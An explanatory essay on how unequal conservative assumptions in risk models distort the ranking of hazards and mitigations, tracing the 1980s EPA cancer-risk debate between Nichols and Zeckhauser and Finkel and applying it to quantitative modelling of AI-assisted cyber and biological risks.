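# Comparing unlike hazards: how assumptions in risk models change the ranking of mitigations

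## Risk models, conservative assumptions and rankings

Risk analysts estimate how much harm a hazard is likely to do so that regulators, companies and laboratories can decide how to respond. The evidence is often thin, so analysts tend to choose high estimates to avoid understating the harm. This does little damage when only one hazard is under study. But when someone compares two hazards and the analysts were more cautious about one of them, that one looks larger than it is, and money or effort may go to the wrong place. Economists and risk analysts argued over this problem in the 1980s in the context of American cancer regulation, and it has returned with recent attempts to quantify the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

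### Hazard, risk and risk model

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a toxic chemical, a busy road or an AI system that can write malicious software. Risk also depends on what people do to protect themselves from the hazard. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with an ocean crossing. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth.

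Kaplan and Garrick define risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario, with its likelihood and consequences, is one row of a table, and the risk is the whole table. They disliked the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" and preferred to say probability *and* consequence. Multiplication makes a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equal to one certain death, which most people regard as different situations.

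If an analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and adds up their probabilities starting from the worst, she gets a curve showing the chance of at least each level of damage. Two such curves can cross. For example, one factory may have more small accidents while another has a greater chance of a disaster, and the curves alone are not enough to determine which risk is bigger. Kaplan and Garrick called such risks not "linearly comparable". To rank them, someone has to reduce each curve to a single number, and they warned that this loses a great deal of information. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes risk as they did, as a probability distribution over outcomes.

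International standards do not all define "risk" the same way. In the general standard ISO 31000, risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives and can be good or bad, while in the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 it combines the probability and the severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two and adopts the safety definition, which is also the one that matters for comparing hazards. The paper uses "mitigation" only for measures that lower the likelihood or severity of harm, which excludes insurance because it only moves the loss to somebody else.

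A risk model is a causal chain from hazard to harm with a number, or a range of numbers, on each step. The simplest form has three factors:

annual harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) models AI-assisted cyber attacks this way. It splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of tries each one makes, since AI could both draw in more attackers and let each of them work faster. It also splits the probability of success into a probability for each step, and multiplies these where an attacker has to complete every step.

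As an invented example, suppose ten criminal groups each try twice a year to attack a network. To succeed, a group must get into the network (probability 0.4), move around it undetected (0.5) and extract a payment (0.25). Multiplying these gives a 0.05 chance of success, so on average one of the 20 attempts succeeds each year. If a success costs the victim $10 million, the annual harm is $10 million. If an AI system raises the chance of getting in from 0.4 to 0.6, the annual harm rises to $15 million. The extra $5 million is the uplift, the increase in risk that AI assistance causes.

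This arithmetic gives the average harm only if the factors are uncorrelated, and in practice they may not be. Murray and colleagues expect more attackers to try as the chance of success rises, but their models omit this link for simplicity. They also stress that an AI system's capabilities are only the source of risk. A high score on hacking tests is one input to the model, and the number of attackers, their targets and the cost of a breach have to be estimated separately.

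### Ranges, averages and cautious values

An estimate such as a 0.4 chance of getting into a network is uncertain. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) attribute the uncertainty about AI partly to the lack of historical data and partly to developers' inability, so far, to predict a system's behaviour from a blueprint of its internal workings. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. A computer draws one value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation), so the answer is a range as well.

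Sooner or later somebody has to pick one value out of the range, and the choice matters most when the range is lopsided. Imagine a chemical in a country's drinking water. After reviewing the evidence, toxicologists regard twenty figures for the annual number of deaths as equally likely:

| Deaths per year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many of the twenty figures | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

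The most common figure, the mode, is 1. The median is 2: the truth is as likely to lie above the middle of the list as below it. The mean, also called the expected value, weights each possible value by its probability and comes to 10. The 95th percentile, which the true number has a 5 percent chance of exceeding, is 40. Mode, median and mean are all central estimates, values meant to represent an uncertain quantity without deliberate caution, and here they differ by a factor of ten. (Which of them to prefer is a dispute of its own.)

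The mean is higher than 17 of the 20 figures because a few very high values pull it up. Real data can show the same pattern. *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, an article Finkel adapted from a 1989 paper, cites a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 5,000 Pennsylvania homes. The average level was about 10 picocuries per litre, yet a randomly selected house had only about a 20 percent chance of exceeding it. Those figures describe differences between houses rather than doubt about a single number, but the arithmetic is the same.

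Analysts often use the lognormal distribution when an estimate may be wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. The natural logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, and sigma, the standard deviation of that logarithm, determines how large the factor is. With a sigma of 1, there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the true value lies within a factor of 2.7 of the median. The mean is then about 1.6 times the median, and the 95th percentile about 5 times. With a sigma of 2, the factor rises to 7.4, the mean is also 7.4 times the median, and the 95th percentile is about 27 times. A cautious estimate, such as the 95th percentile, therefore moves further from the median as uncertainty grows. The lognormal suits risk models that multiply many independent factors, because the logarithm of the product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. Murray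 and colleagues mention it as an option for costs, although they use distributions with fixed upper and lower bounds.

A conservative assumption is a value that an analyst chooses because it gives a high estimate of risk, so that the true risk is unlikely to be higher. For the chemical, 40 deaths a year would be a conservative estimate. A worst case is the most harmful outcome or condition that the analyst is willing to consider, here 100 deaths, and it depends on that willingness as much as on the evidence. Caution is gratuitous when available evidence or a little research would show the pessimistic assumption to be implausible. Finkel describes a common shortcut in which the assessor assumes that the most exposed person is at the boundary of a chemical plant, downwind, 24 hours a day. This is nearly right at some sites, but at others a check of the surroundings would have shown that nobody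 lives anywhere near the boundary.

### Limits, rankings and the choice of mitigation

People use risk models to judge whether a risk is below a limit, which of two risks is larger, and which mitigation removes the most harm for its cost. A cautious estimate can be useful for checking a risk against a limit but misleading when comparing risks or mitigations.

Suppose a regulator will ban the chemical if it causes more than 50 deaths a year. The conservative estimate is 40, so the chemical passes, and the regulator can be at least 95 percent confident that passing it was correct. The conservative estimate is useful here because the conclusion holds even if the central estimates are too low. But it can't show that a risk exceeds the limit. If it had been 80, the regulator would have learned only that the risk might be too high. Real limits can be very strict. Murray and colleagues cite American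 aviation rules, which require that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours.

The regulator must also consider unlit road junctions. Ten years of police records put the deaths there at an average of 20 a year, and a cautious estimate from the same records is 22. Street lighting would prevent 30 percent of the junction deaths, and water filters would prevent 40 percent of the deaths from the chemical. The two mitigations cost the same, and the budget covers only one.

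| | Expected value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Junction deaths per year | 20 | 22 |
| Chemical deaths per year | 10 | 40 |
| Deaths per year that lighting prevents | 6 | 6.6 |
| Deaths per year that filters prevent | 4 | 16 |

On expected values, the roads are twice as dangerous as the chemical, and lighting is the better purchase. A regulator who compares the counted road deaths with the cautious figure for the chemical will conclude that the chemical is more dangerous and the filters are the better purchase. If she buys the filters, she saves two fewer lives a year on average than if she had bought the lighting. This is unequal conservatism (asymmetric conservatism in the older literature), in which hazards are estimated with different degrees of caution and then compared. Using the 95th percentile for both hazards does not remove the problem, as the right-hand column of the table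 shows. It multiplies the chemical's expected toll by four and the road toll by 1.1, because the evidence about the chemical is poorer. When a model uses conservative values at several steps, their effects also multiply, and this stacking makes the result more extreme than any of the individual values.

Even a correct ranking of hazards is not enough to choose a mitigation, because a mitigation's value depends on how much harm it removes, not on the size of the hazard. If the only road measure available were new warning signs that prevented 5 percent of junction deaths, the signs would save one life a year and the filters would save four. The filters would then be the right choice, although the roads would remain the larger hazard. Kaplan and Garrick similarly argued that before paying for a safer design, we should ask what else the money could buy, since spending it on automobile safety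 or cleaner drinking water might reduce risk much more.

That comparison requires an estimate of the harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper to Murray and colleagues' method, finds that AI developers typically set a level of dangerous capability and attach mitigations to it without measuring the risk itself. They therefore cannot know how much the mitigations reduce that risk.

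### What makes hazards unlike

The roads and the chemical represent two hazards from the original debate. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) compared deaths in motor vehicle accidents, which officials count accurately, with cancers from environmental chemicals, which scientists mostly have to infer from heavily exposed workers or from laboratory animals given very high doses. In the American argument over air bags, a twofold difference between estimates of lives saved seemed very large, whereas estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more. Good accident records limit how far anyone can exaggerate road deaths, but there are no such records to limit estimates for a chemical.

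AI-assisted cybercrime and an AI-assisted biological attack make a similar pair. Murray and colleagues began with cyber attacks because AI is already raising the risk there and because the field is suited to quantitative modelling. Touzet and colleagues note that many organisations do not publish their breaches, so the data are still much worse than road statistics. But attacks are frequent, and an analyst can check a model's output against reported losses. For biological attacks, the main evidence is that there have been hardly any in recent years. This sets an upper limit on the historical rate but gives little idea of how far below that limit the true rate lies. The analyst has to estimate each step in a long chain, from a person with the intention to attack, through production and release, to the spread of a disease. Most of these estimates come from expert judgement, and the analyst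 can choose a cautious value for each one.

The harms also differ in kind. Murray and colleagues count cyber damage in dollars, while the main concern in a biological attack is loss of life. Kaplan and Garrick treated such harms as separate dimensions of the same risk, and anyone who wants a single ranking must first decide how many dollars count as much as a death. Risks from the most advanced AI are even harder to rank. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a proposal for evaluating them, starts from the observation that many of the potential harms have neither occurred nor been meaningfully imagined.

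A single AI system can pose several such hazards. Its risk profile consists of these hazards and the likelihood, severity and uncertainty of each. A developer with a limited safety budget has to compare them. Nichols and Zeckhauser would have decision-makers rely on the expected value of each risk and keep deliberate caution out of the estimates. Finkel would drop gratuitous conservative assumptions but keep prudent ones, because he thinks central estimates also contain value judgements about how bad it is to overestimate or underestimate a risk. Touzet and colleagues draw on nuclear power and aviation. They would use pessimistic assumptions for pass-or-fail tests against specified accidents, and best estimates for the risk profile.

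## The case for comparing hazards by expected value

Nichols and Zeckhauser, economists at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, aimed their argument at American agencies that regulate cancer risks, above all the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In September 1986, shortly before their article appeared, the EPA had issued guidelines asking its analysts for a "plausible upper bound", a figure that the true risk almost certainly does not exceed. The agency's own Carcinogen Assessment Group admitted that the plausible lower bound was usually zero, but the officials who decided on regulations rarely heard this or learned the most likely figure. Most of these officials knew that the estimates tended to be high, but Nichols and Zeckhauser thought that far fewer realised how many separate steps had raised them.

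### How the EPA arrived at a cancer estimate

Analysts first estimated how much of a substance entered the environment. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, though few did. They assumed that manufacturers would use a new dye for 40 years, though the average dye lasted less than a third as long. The errors tended to be largest early on, when the agency had the least data and was still deciding what to regulate. In the late 1970s, it gave high priority to benzene from plants that make maleic anhydride, an industrial chemical, because its early emission estimates were about five times as high as its final ones.

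Analysts next estimated exposure by combining a computer model of how the pollutant would spread with data on where people lived. For the benzene plants, they used weather data from Pittsburgh, where the conditions that keep pollution near the ground are common. The industry, which had a stake in the result, redid the calculation with local weather for each plant and concluded that the EPA's figures were on average more than 50 percent too high. The models also predicted outdoor concentrations and did not account for time spent indoors. Most estimates for contaminated groundwater ignored the possibility that residents would learn of the contamination and drink something else.

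The third step, extrapolating from high doses to low ones, was the most problematic. The risks were usually 1 in 10,000 or less over a lifetime, which is hard to detect even in a very large population, so scientists began with data on heavily exposed workers or laboratory animals. The EPA typically used the "one-hit" model, which assumes that a single molecule can cause cancer and makes risk proportional to dose at low doses. In nearly all the rival models, risk falls faster than dose. If it falls with the square of the dose, for example, a dose 1,000 times lower carries a risk a million times lower, compared with 1,000 times lower in the one-hit model. The one-hit estimates were often hundreds or thousands of times higher than the alternatives, and no experiment could show which was right.

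When the EPA had data for several doses, it fitted a more flexible "multistage" model. It then replaced the best-fitting linear term with the largest one consistent with the data at the 95 percent confidence level. This usually doubled or tripled the estimate, and occasionally raised it by several orders of magnitude.

Finally, analysts had to convert animal doses into human ones. They could scale by body weight or by surface area, and scaling by surface area gives a risk estimate about 13 times higher with mouse data and about 6 times higher with rat data. Tests on more than one species gave little reason to prefer either method, and the EPA chose surface area. It counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones, though most benign tumours never become malignant. It also used data from the most sensitive strain of animal, mainly because some people are unusually sensitive too. Nichols and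 Zeckhauser replied that other people are less sensitive than average, so an estimate for the whole population should include them.

Many of these choices look reasonable alone, but their effects multiply. Setting each of five factors at twice its expected value makes the result 32 times too high. For one dry-cleaning fluid, choosing between two values at each of three steps changed the estimate by a factor of 35,000.

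### Why the ranking changes

Nichols and Zeckhauser object that analysts overstate some risks by a larger factor than others, which can put hazards in the wrong order. They grant that if every estimate were too high by the same factor, the public would worry too much but the ranking would be correct. Suppose substance A has a true risk of 2 and substance B a true risk of 1, and analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. The estimates are then 4 for A and 10 for B, so officials will conclude that B is two and a half times as dangerous as A and regulate it more strictly. If A and B are competing pesticides, a ban on B will lead farmers to use more of A, and cancers will increase.

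Uniform guidelines don't solve this. If analysts always use the most sensitive species, a chemical will tend to look worse the more species it has been tested on. If they count benign tumours, they penalise the substances that cause them. When the rules for animal data are more cautious than those for human data, chemicals with only animal tests look worse than chemicals with studies of workers. More generally, upper bounds exaggerate the least understood hazards most. This bias is particularly strong against new products, because nobody yet knows how people will use them, and the risks of the older products they would replace often go unassessed.

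The main real example is a dispute over leaded petrol. In 1985 the EPA decided to tighten the limit on lead in petrol. It estimated that this would mean 150,000 fewer children with potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood, and might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from cardiovascular disease among middle-aged men. The estimated benefits were at least three times the costs. Critics objected that petrol with less lead was likely to contain more benzene, which causes cancer.

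Analysts estimated the harms of benzene and lead by different methods, so the estimates were not comparable. For benzene, they extrapolated linearly from workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million to outdoor air with several parts per billion, a concentration roughly 100,000 times lower. They applied the result to the entire US population, although the studies covered working-age men. For lead, they counted only effects that researchers had observed at or near current levels of exposure. They left out children below the official danger level, although many studies suggested harm at about half that level. The best data on heart disease covered white men aged 40 to 59, so the analysts counted no cardiovascular benefit for anyone else. Using the benzene methods for lead would have made the lead estimate many times higher.

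Yet the distortion did not change the decision. Even the cautious estimate for benzene was fewer than four cancers a year from service stations, and it would have had to be more than a thousand times larger to match the possible deaths from lead. Further analysis also suggested that the rule would reduce benzene overall, because fewer drivers would ruin their catalytic converters by putting leaded petrol in cars that needed unleaded. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought this finding probably mattered more politically than the low cancer estimate. The case is good evidence that agencies applied very different degrees of caution to hazards they were comparing, but it is not an example of a reversed ranking.

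They cited a review by the economist John Morrall as evidence that money had gone to the wrong places. He found that health regulations, in practice mostly cancer regulations, tended to cost much more per life saved than safety regulations. Correcting the inflated cancer estimates would widen that gap, since each rule would then save fewer lives for the same money. *Risk Within Reason* (Zeckhauser and Viscusi, 1990) quotes figures from the same review that range from $200,000 per life saved for fire protection in aircraft cabins to $132 million for a rule on a synthetic hormone in cattle feed. It also mentions another cause. Aviation regulators had traditionally valued a life only by lost earnings, while the EPA set its air quality standards without considering cost. Better risk estimates would not have removed that difference, so these figures can't show how much of the waste came from unequal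 caution.

### Averages, and who should be cautious

The proposed remedy has two parts. Scientists should report several estimates with the probability that each is correct, and officials should base most health decisions on the expected value. Suppose one set of assumptions puts a chemical's cancer risk at 1 in 100,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000, and scientists give the first a 90 percent chance of being right and the second 10 percent. The expected value is

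0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000 = 1.9/100,000

or about 2 in 100,000. This is a fifth of the conservative estimate but nearly twice the most likely one. Nichols and Zeckhauser therefore reject the most likely value as well, because it ignores the chance that the risk is ten times higher.

They also wanted to separate estimating a risk, which is mainly a scientific job, from deciding what to do about it, which requires political, ethical and economic judgement. An analyst who picks surface area over body weight because it is safer has made a policy choice, but the official who receives the estimate will probably take it for a scientific finding. Giving the official a huge range instead would leave her to judge which scientific model was more plausible. If the range comes with probabilities, she can still be as cautious as she likes, but she has to be open about it. In practice, officials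 who know that analysts always exaggerate may also start discounting the estimates by guesswork, and fall back on what industry can afford or on short-term politics.

The usual defence of the upper bound is that people are risk averse. Nichols and Zeckhauser answer it with a choice between two chemicals. Chemical A carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5 percent chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000. B's overall risk is therefore 5 percent of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000. Many people would pick A because B might be ten times worse, but that choice doubles their chance of cancer.

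Risk aversion doesn't justify choosing A. It explains why someone might pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100. She accepts a small, certain loss to avoid the chance of a very large one. She can't make that trade with the chemicals, because she either gets cancer or doesn't, and she can change only the probability.

Zeckhauser and Viscusi go further and argue that an uncertain option can be better than a known one with the same average. Suppose a doctor has two patients to treat one after the other. The established therapy cures half of all patients, while an experimental therapy is equally likely to cure everyone or no one. The two are equally good for a single patient, but with two patients the doctor should try the experimental therapy first, repeat it if it works, and switch if it fails. This cures 1.25 patients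 on average, against 1 with the established therapy. Strict regulation of uncertain risks prevents this kind of learning.

This works only if the result arrives in time to change course. According to the same article, cancers often appear after long delays and have several causes, which makes precise conclusions impossible. The argument is therefore much weaker for carcinogens than for medical treatments, and it fails for a hazard whose first bad outcome is irreversible and affects everyone.

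Nichols and Zeckhauser accepted that their remedy was a long-term goal. Nobody had an objective way to assign probabilities for the steps from high to low doses and from animals to people, so a number of experts would have to give subjective ones. Those steps also exaggerate risk the most, and some critics reject averaging across rival theories. But other changes could begin at once, such as using realistic exposure assumptions and all the animal results. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought a better method of fitting the dose-response model could alone halve the overestimation.

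### Aversion to cancer and to catastrophe

Many people consider cancer a worse way to die than a heart attack. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that a society with this preference should give each cancer death more weight when it sets policy, rather than exaggerate the probability of cancer. They compare this to a school system that cares most about weak readers, which would value those pupils' progress more highly but would not overstate how well a reading programme works for them. They also doubt that cancer deaths obviously deserve extra weight, because cancer tends to strike later in life than road accidents and so takes fewer years of life.

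The case for expected value is harder to make when one option could cause a catastrophe. Suppose chemicals A and B are pesticides and the regulator will allow one of them, exposing 100,000 people. (The article gives a million, but its cancer figures fit 100,000.) Pesticide A will cause about 10 extra cancers a year. Pesticide B has a 5 percent chance of causing 100 and will otherwise cause none, so its expected toll is 5. Some people would still choose A because its worst case is smaller. The same reasoning is common in debates about nuclear power, and some observers have proposed that the loss from an accident grows with the square of the number of people it kills. One accident that killed 1,000 people would then be as bad as a million accidents that each killed one person.

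Nichols and Zeckhauser were "extremely skeptical" of such views and considered them largely irrelevant to environmental carcinogens, whose victims are too few and too scattered to form a disaster. In a study using all the standard cautious assumptions, the EPA had attributed fewer than 2,000 of the 850,000 cancers Americans contracted each year to several dozen airborne substances. They also argued that even if a large accident is worse than the same number of separate deaths, that is no reason to inflate the risk estimate.

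Under the square rule, pesticide A's loss is 10², or 100, and pesticide B's expected loss is 5 percent of 100², or 500. The regulator should now choose A, and she reaches that answer without distorting the probabilities. (The choice switches once the loss grows faster than about the 1.3rd power of the number of cancers.) She could not have done this calculation if scientists had told her only the expected tolls of 10 and 5. For hazards that might kill many people at once, she needs the probability of each possible toll, much like the table of scenarios that Kaplan and Garrick recommended. She should then compare the hazards by expected *loss*, which may rank them differently from the expected number of deaths.

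Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, adapts the example of the two chemicals to a group of 1,000 people and adds further cases. Each case has an expected toll of one death. The last column applies the square rule.

| Risk to a group of 1,000 | Chance of at least one death | Expected loss under the square rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of dying | 63% | 2 |
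| 10 percent chance that everyone has a separate 1 in 100 chance of dying | 10% | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 die together | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Two people each have a 1 in 2 chance of dying, the rest none | 75% | 1.5 |

Linnerooth-Buyer distinguishes two reasons for disliking the third case more than the first. One is an aversion to large numbers of deaths, which the square rule expresses. The other is an aversion to a shared fate, in which one chance event decides for everybody and nobody has any control. The economists' case rests on expected utility theory, in which only outcomes have value and how the odds arise is irrelevant, so the second aversion counts as irrational. She doubts that the theory should settle the matter, because many people keep this kind of preference after someone has pointed out the inconsistency.

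The fourth case raises another difficulty, which she takes from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. It ranks best of the four under the square rule, so anyone who wants to avoid large death tolls should prefer to put the whole danger on two people rather than spread it over a thousand. Most people would call that unfair. Adding up expected deaths raises a similar problem. The reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate* objects that population totals give little weight to pollution from a waste site that threatens only a few neighbours.

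These are serious objections to using expected deaths as the only measure of harm, but none of them is a reason to raise the probabilities. The economists' argument still holds on that narrower point. As Zeckhauser and Viscusi write, "Adjusting the probabilities amounts to lying to ourselves about what we expect."

### Later versions

Much of the later advocacy came from people and institutions that favour lighter regulation. The 1986 article appeared in *Regulation*, a magazine that the libertarian Cato Institute was publishing by 1991. That year the magazine published Belzer's *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment*, which makes a similar argument. Belzer was an economist at the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which had criticised the agencies' methods in 1990. One of his examples is the fumigant ethylene dibromide, which kept vermin and mould out of grain until the government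 banned it. Mould can produce aflatoxin, a natural carcinogen, and by his figures the aflatoxin in one peanut butter sandwich posed about 75 times the cancer risk of a day's dietary exposure to the fumigant. The ban may therefore have increased the total risk, though he does not estimate how much extra aflatoxin people ate.

Belzer (2012) returned to the subject in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, written for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which describes itself as a source of market-oriented ideas. He shows that caution can differ within a single agency. The EPA's standard assumptions about body weight and drinking water overstated the average adult's dose by a factor of slightly more than two, while an assumption that people spend 24 hours a day outdoors overstated exposure to outdoor air by a factor of about five, at least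 if the pollutant stays outdoors. An airborne chemical could therefore look more than twice as bad as an equally dangerous one in water. Belzer also concedes that the 95th percentile of an extremely lopsided distribution can be lower than its mean. For a lognormal distribution, this happens when sigma exceeds about 3.3, and the expected value is then the more cautious choice.

Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, compared risk estimates based on the EPA's conservative values with estimates based on mean values at 141 sites in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. The conservative values gave estimates 27 times as high. With mean values, over 40 percent of the sites that required cleanup would have moved into the range where cleanup was optional. This is strong evidence that using conservative values changes decisions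 about whether a site passes a limit. It is weaker evidence about rankings, because a factor of 27 at every site would leave their order unchanged.

The EPA did lower some of its estimates. Finkel, who defends prudent assumptions, reports that the agency reconsidered several chemicals in the late 1980s, perhaps because of such arguments, and that every revision it proposed lowered the estimated risk, generally by about a factor of 10. Correcting estimates one at a time can create a new inconsistency, because a chemical the agency has not yet revisited will look about ten times worse than an equally risky one that it has.

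In 2025 the Trump administration adopted part of the argument in an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order criticises the use of RCP 8.5, a worst-case climate scenario that assumes more coal will be burned by the end of the century than is estimated to be recoverable. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard Science*, agencies may now rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions only where the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. This differs from using expected values, because an agency that ignored the 5 percent chance that chemical B is dangerous would put its risk at zero instead of the expected value of 1 in 20,000.

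David Michaels and Wendy Wagner object in *Science* that Trump's "gold standard science" order lets political appointees override agency scientists (summarised in Environmental Health News, *Trump’s “gold standard science” order gives politics control over public health*). Nichols and Zeckhauser had wanted to separate estimates from decisions partly to stop officials from altering the science to suit their policies.

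## The case for keeping conservative assumptions

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to estimate risks neutrally and leave the caution to officials. Finkel, a research fellow at the policy institute Resources for the Future, replied in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) that no single estimate is neutral. He thought critics of the EPA had noticed the steps that raise its estimates but overlooked those that lower them. He did not defend everything the agency did, though, and he conceded a good deal to them on the ranking of hazards.

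### What a single number implies

Anyone who reduces a range to one number has to decide how bad it is to be too high or too low. The 95th percentile has a 95 percent chance of being too high and a 5 percent chance of being too low, so choosing it treats an underestimate as 19 times (95/5) as bad as an overestimate. Choosing the median treats the two errors as equally bad. The mode suits someone who wants to be right as often as possible and doesn't care about the size or direction of the misses.

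Finkel's *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (National Academies, 1994) later illustrated the point with a trip to the airport. Suppose, using invented numbers, that being a minute late is as bad for a traveller as waiting 19 minutes at the gate. Leaving a minute earlier adds a minute of waiting on the days when she would have been on time and removes a minute of lateness on the other days. She should leave early enough to be late only 5 percent of the time, because at that point the extra waiting (0.95 × 1) equals the benefit of less lateness (0.05 × 19). If she allowed only the median journey time, she would be late for half her flights.

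A regulator can err by spending too much money for the lives saved or by saving too few lives for the money. Finkel argued that Congress and the public clearly prefer the first error. This is plausible when the only alternative is saving money, but much less so when a regulator must divide a fixed budget between two hazards. If she overestimates the deaths from a chemical in drinking water and so doesn't light the road junctions, people die on the roads because of her mistake. There is no obvious reason to count a death from the chemical as 19 times as bad as a death on the road. Finkel is right that central estimates contain value judgements, but that isn't a reason to compare hazards by their 95th percentiles.

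### Gratuitous and prudent caution

By Finkel's test, a cautious assumption is gratuitous if it would look less and less plausible as the assessor collected more data. For example, some assessors assumed the worst about dioxin in soil that people swallow, without asking how much of it binds permanently to the soil, so that the body never absorbs it.

A prudent assumption allows for the possibility that more data would raise the estimate. Finkel's main example is the EPA's use of an upper confidence limit for animal tests. If 2 out of 50 rodents develop tumours, the best estimate of each animal's risk is 4 percent. But if the true risk were 10 percent, a test on 50 animals would still produce two tumours or fewer about 11 percent of the time, so the data don't rule out 10 percent. Finkel compares the regulator to the owner of a baseball team whose player demands a million-dollar raise after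 hitting .800 in his first two games. The owner would wait for at least 100 at-bats, but the regulator can't expect that much more data because animal tests are too slow and expensive to keep repeating.

He also used an example from Dennis Paustenbach, one of the critics, to argue against them. Two laboratories run the same animal study, and their results differ by a single tumour. The best-fitting curve gives a low-dose risk of 1 in 1.7 million in one laboratory and about 1 in 10,000 in the other, a 174-fold difference. The upper confidence limits differ by only about 25 percent. If regulators ranked chemicals by the best-fitting curve, one could move far up or down the list because a few rodents avoided tumours by chance or a pathologist missed one.

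This is a strong objection to ranking by the most likely value, but Nichols and Zeckhauser had rejected that too. An expected value would allow for the chance that the reassuring study was a fluke. The stability of the upper limit also doesn't make it accurate. Finkel acknowledges that it may sometimes hide real differences between chemicals, which is a serious drawback in a ranking.

### Steps that are less cautious than they look

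Finkel thought critics exaggerated the combined effect of the cautious assumptions in the EPA's procedure. He also doubted their frequent claim that every choice in it raised the risk estimate. The agency used results from the most sensitive animals tested, but it usually had only four groups to choose from: male and female rats, and male and female mice. The most sensitive of these may still be less sensitive than humans.

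Even the straight-line model, in which risk is proportional to dose, can underestimate risk, because risk sometimes falls more slowly than dose. Vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, causes liver cancer after enzymes convert it into a more dangerous substance. At high doses the enzymes are already working at full capacity, so more vinyl chloride does little more harm. John Bailar and colleagues at Harvard estimated its potency from animals that had breathed 2,500 and 6,000 parts per million, and again from eight groups that had breathed between 0 and 200. The low-dose groups gave an estimate nine times as high. An analyst with only the high-dose results would have understated the risk ninefold, despite using a supposedly cautious model.

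Bailar's group found the same kind of curve for a significant number of other chemicals. By 1994, though, Finkel accepted that the curve was plausible only for particular substances, not yet as a general rule. The straight-line model may therefore understate some risks while greatly overstating others, so applying it to every chemical doesn't make the estimates equally cautious.

Better data do not always lower a risk estimate. At a smelter in Tacoma, the EPA cut its estimate of arsenic emissions from the main stacks to about a quarter, but found that leaks from valves and other equipment were about twice what it had assumed. The leaks were closer to the ground, where people would breathe them, so the two corrections roughly cancelled out.

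Sometimes a new model makes a risk estimate less cautious without anyone deciding that it should. In 1987 the EPA lowered its potency estimate for methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of about nine, relying on an industry model of how mice and humans process the chemical. The model needs 46 biological values, many of them uncertain, and the agency used a single best estimate for each. Two government scientists then ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. According to Finkel, their results implied that if the EPA had still wanted a 95th percentile, it might have raised the original figure by half. Instead, the agency put a figure closer to a central estimate on a list of upper limits.

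Finkel adds that the costs of mitigation can be exaggerated. According to a 1974 industry study, a proposed workplace limit for vinyl chloride would force PVC manufacturers to raise prices by about 80 percent or shut down. By April 1975, after a court had upheld the limit, the major producers expected price rises of about 5 percent. If analysts remove the caution from their risk estimates but keep inflated cost estimates, mitigations will look like worse value than they are.

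### Whether caution can make up for omissions

Engineers add safety margins partly to cover failures they haven't foreseen. Finkel argues that cautious steps in a cancer risk assessment can similarly make up for dangers the assessment leaves out. Assessments traditionally covered people who drank contaminated water or breathed contaminated air. But people may take in more of some chemicals by breathing the vapour from a hot shower than by drinking the water. Dioxin may reach people mainly through vegetables, or through milk from cows that have eaten contaminated plants. An assessment of a rural waste site that counts only today's residents will underestimate the risk if a town grows up around it.

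The standard method's most important omission may be differences in susceptibility between people. Finkel tentatively estimated from data on lung and colorectal cancer that 5 percent of people are at least 25 times as susceptible as the typical person, and another 5 percent are at least 25 times less susceptible. This corresponds to a lognormal distribution with a sigma of about 2, whose mean is roughly seven times its median. If the test animals are as susceptible as the typical person, the method's risk estimate will understate the average risk about sevenfold. If they are more susceptible than 95 percent of people, it will overstate the average risk, but by less than a factor of four.

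Finkel admits that it is "intellectually unsatisfying" to reach a reasonable answer through errors that happen to cancel out. But he thinks anyone who wants to correct one step should have to show that the correction will not make the overall estimate worse.

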